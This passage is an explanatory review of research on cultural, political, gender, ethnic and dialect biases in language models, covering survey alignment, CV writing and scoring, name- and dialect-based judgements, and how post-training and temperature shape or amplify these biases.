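In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though China's government requires Chinese models to embody socialist values. They gave ten models from each country a questionnaire about moral principles and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. On the World Values Survey, the lean towards American answers was about ten times as large as the difference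 in lean between the Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

The moral questionnaire was a poor test of Chinese values, because the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's answers. The World Values Survey did not have this problem, so its result is stronger evidence.

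*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, which found that the ideology of 19 models did differ by place of origin. Both findings could be right, because Chinese and American models may disagree on some subjects and still all be closer to Americans than to Chinese people on divorce.

Models can also give advice that reflects an outdated stereotype of a country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini personal dilemmas set in ten countries and compared their advice with local survey answers. On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, because the models followed a traditional stereotype instead of Japanese people's current survey answers. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), all 17 models chose the Nordic option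 most often when they could choose freely between options based on different regions' values.

### Too little variety

One of the models Santurkar and colleagues tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerated the views of a typical Democrat.

Newer models differ a good deal in how consistently they answer. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 to 54% and DeepSeek V4 to 15%. One person would also give much the same answer 20 times, so consistency isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when a researcher uses a model as a substitute for a whole population, or when millions of people ask the same model for advice.

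Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country can replace one narrow set of answers with another. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the probability was 73.9%, but about 31% of Russians choose that answer. Still, such prompts often bring a model's answers closer to the country's average. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues found that naming the country improved the match for 71–81% of countries with the later GPT models.

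A model could perfectly match a population's answers on every survey question and still not reproduce its beliefs. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier studies treated questions as independent and ignored how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who object to divorce may be more likely to object to abortion. A model could get both percentages right while combining the two opinions in ways that few people do.

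### How much the wording matters

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions, with instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They placed the answers on a map that social scientists use to compare countries' values. All ten models that answered enough questions landed in the half of the map for "self-expression" values, as in earlier studies that found a Western lean. But changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved.

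Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, though its answers typically varied by only about one point on a ten-point scale.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread from repeating the question + spread from rewording it) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases, which is a good reason to ignore claims that one model is slightly more Scandinavian than another. A high ratio isn't evidence against the shared Western lean, because its denominator is the difference between models. If every model leaned the same way by the same amount, that difference would be tiny and the ratio would be high, even though the lean was real.

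### Writing CVs

Census data can show whether stereotypes about workers' ages are accurate. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) report no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce. They asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same occupation, the women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

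So the CVs match the internet rather than the workforce, and they don't exaggerate a real difference in the workforce either. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in images from Google, Wikipedia and other sites, and that nine older language models associated women with youth. In one of these models, GPT-2 Large, the correlation between how male a social category seemed and how old it seemed was 0.87.

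The researchers say that ChatGPT amplifies this bias. It does spread the bias further, but a gap of 1.6 years doesn't show that the model makes the bias stronger than it was in the training text. Among celebrities pictured on the film website IMDb, the gap was 6.5 years.

GPT-4o mini then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each extra year added about 0.04 points more to men's scores than to women's. Over 30 years that adds up to 1.2 points, which is small but could matter if an employer interviews only the top scorers from a long list. Young women scored higher than young men, so the bias doesn't always favour men.

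### Judging applicants by their names

Names that suggest an ethnic group also affect models' answers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of short biographies that differed only in the first name, and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about each person.

All 19 models judged people with Black or Arab names more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 and 7.6 percentage points respectively. By contrast, when researchers send matched applications to real employers, the employers call back fewer applicants with minority names.

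On other questions, the same models' answers matched familiar stereotypes. They described people with Black names as self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with white names. They also described people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, a combination also found in studies of human stereotypes about Asian professionals.

Törnberg attributes the reversal to developers overcorrecting the bias that outsiders can most easily check. This is plausible, since comparing two names on identical CVs is the best-known test of discrimination in hiring. But Törnberg tested only finished models, so the experiment can't show that post-training caused the reversal.

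### Associations that direct questions miss

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 existing tests of bias. When a question described two people but didn't say which of them had done something, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. It also mostly disagreed with openly sexist statements.

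The researchers then tried an indirect method based on the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. For the test of gender and science,

bias = (share of "girl" words that are arts subjects) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

In one reply, GPT-4 labelled five arts subjects and two sciences "girl", and five sciences and two arts subjects "boy". That reply's bias score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where random labels would average about 0 and perfectly stereotyped labels would score 1. In another reply, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black".

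Bai and colleagues also designed decision tasks to accompany the word lists. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. It tended to suggest Julia for the wedding workshop. Workforce statistics could not make this the right answer, because the choice was between two particular people GPT-4 had just invented.

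Across eight models, both the word lists and the decisions showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. The tests used 33,600 different prompts, so unlucky wording is unlikely to explain the bias. All the models had been post-trained with human feedback.

The design pushes models towards extreme answers. Someone who has to divide "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben has little except gender to go on, and might give "wedding" to Julia without believing that women belong at weddings. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked it about one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

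GPT-4's decisions tended to be more biased when its word lists were more biased, but it did both tasks in the same prompt, so the decisions may simply have been consistent with what it had just written, such as "wedding – Julia". The decisions are more worrying than the word lists because employers ask models to choose between people.

### Dialect

The way people write can reveal their background even when they don't mention it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent"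 and "lazy". They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects.

The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans only with positive adjectives when asked about them directly, but produced only negative ones when given text in African American English. The models' associations with the dialect most closely matched the stereotypes that Princeton students reported in 1933, but were even more negative. The comparison isn't quite fair, because students answering a questionnaire can choose to be polite.

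The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with speakers of African American English and 22.8% of cases with speakers of standard English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't fully explain it.

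Newer models have the same problem. The 19 models Törnberg tested all rated texts in African American English as less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. That figure is hard to interpret, because the ratings could reflect the fact that many offices expect standard English rather than a lower opinion of the writer. The models also rated the writers as less intelligent, by 18 points, and less hireable, by 31. These ratings are better evidence of prejudice, although they come from only 15 pairs of texts. The same models had favoured Black names for hiring, so an employer who tested a model only with names would conclude that it had no bias against Black applicants.

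In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on 12 traits. The bias was larger when the models compared the two dialect versions of a tweet side by side than when they rated each one separately, which fits what Bai and colleagues found for decisions. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had found that mentioning race made models more positive, but they asked about African Americans in general rather than labelling a particular tweet, as Kondapally and colleagues did.

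Kondapally and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them.

### Before and after post-training

The best way to separate the influence of the original writers from that of developers and raters is to compare a model before and after post-training. Santurkar and colleagues had several models of each kind. The table gives the alignment of two OpenAI models with groups of Americans:

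| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The pretrained model's answers were closer to those of poorer people than richer people, while the later model's were closer to those of richer people. The later model matched every group less closely than the pretrained model did, at least partly because it put nearly all its probability on one answer. The drop was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes.

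OpenAI had reported that many of its raters were young and had degrees, which fits the change, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that the raters for its commercial products may have been different people. Raters also cannot fully explain the results, because all the models represented people over 65 poorly, including models that no rater had influenced.

Post-training doesn't always move opinions in this direction. A post-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled the pretrained models. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of human-feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. They suspected that its mostly English text and mostly North American raters both contributed to its Western lean.

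Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training text explains the lean, because models trained on a lot of Chinese text have it too. AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, refused to answer questions such as one about national pride, so they couldn't place it on the map. But they asked everything in English, and refusals are weak evidence of which culture a model would otherwise resemble. Their results make a simple link between the language of the training text and the model's values unlikely, but they don't rule out the text as a cause.

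For dialect, the before-and-after comparison gives a clearer answer. Hofmann and colleagues rated the adjectives that models produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first of the two differences is statistically significant. Post-training apparently taught the model what to say about a group without changing what it associated with the group's dialect. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways too, but an explanation based on those differences would have to account for why only one of the two rows changed.

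Developers' choices can also add to dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters meant to remove low-quality text discard much writing in African American English, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of the documents in one large dataset. Developers partly shape the training text here, since they decide what counts as good writing. The paper also reports that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often prefer standard English.

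### Amplification

A model can exaggerate a pattern without having learned anything false. Suppose that 60% of the managers in some training text are men, and that a model has learned this exactly. If the software picks words according to the model's probabilities, 60% of the managers in its stories will be men. But products often adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

share of men = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

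At T = 1, the share stays at 60%. At 0.7, which Guilbeault and colleagues used for ChatGPT, it rises to 64%. As T approaches 0, it rises towards 100%, because the software almost always picks the more likely word. Törnberg used a temperature of 0 for most models, which makes the yes-or-no answers repeatable but can turn a slight preference into a unanimous one. Post-training can also turn a slight preference into a unanimous one when raters consistently prefer one kind of answer.

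Bai and colleagues hypothesise another route, in which raters' feedback strengthens the biases that appear when a model compares two people, because the raters also compare pairs of answers. They also found stronger associations in larger models, as Hofmann and colleagues did for dialect, so building bigger models doesn't by itself remove the problem.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can form new biases from their own experience of making decisions, so some biases may not come from anybody's text. For example, a model might assign jobs to workers from two groups invented for the task, which no writer could have been prejudiced about. If the first worker from one group happens to do well at a job, the model may keep sending that group there and never find out that the other group would have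 done just as well.

### Whether a chat model reflects its training data

"It reflects its training data" is a fair summary of a pretrained model, if "training data" means the text developers kept after filtering. This summary fits the dialect results well, because GPT-3 had the negative associations before any rater was involved and GPT-3.5 still had them afterwards.

The phrase is misleading as a description of a finished product. People normally use it to mean that the answers reflect what people wrote on the internet. This can't explain why text-davinci-003 was closer to rich Americans while davinci was closer to poor ones. It is also unlikely to explain why 19 models preferred applicants with Arab names, since employers tend to do the opposite. Counting ratings and developers' examples as training data would make the phrase more accurate, but it would then mean only that a model's behaviour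 comes from its training, which still ignores the temperature and the system prompt.

The difference matters to anyone who has to fix a biased product. If a company's hiring tool marks down applicants who write in African American English, its engineers can run the same CVs through the pretrained model, the assistant built from it, and the assistant with the company's own instructions. If the bias appears only with the instructions, the company can quickly rewrite them. If the pretrained model already has it, the bias comes partly from the internet and partly from the developer's choice of which parts of the internet to use.
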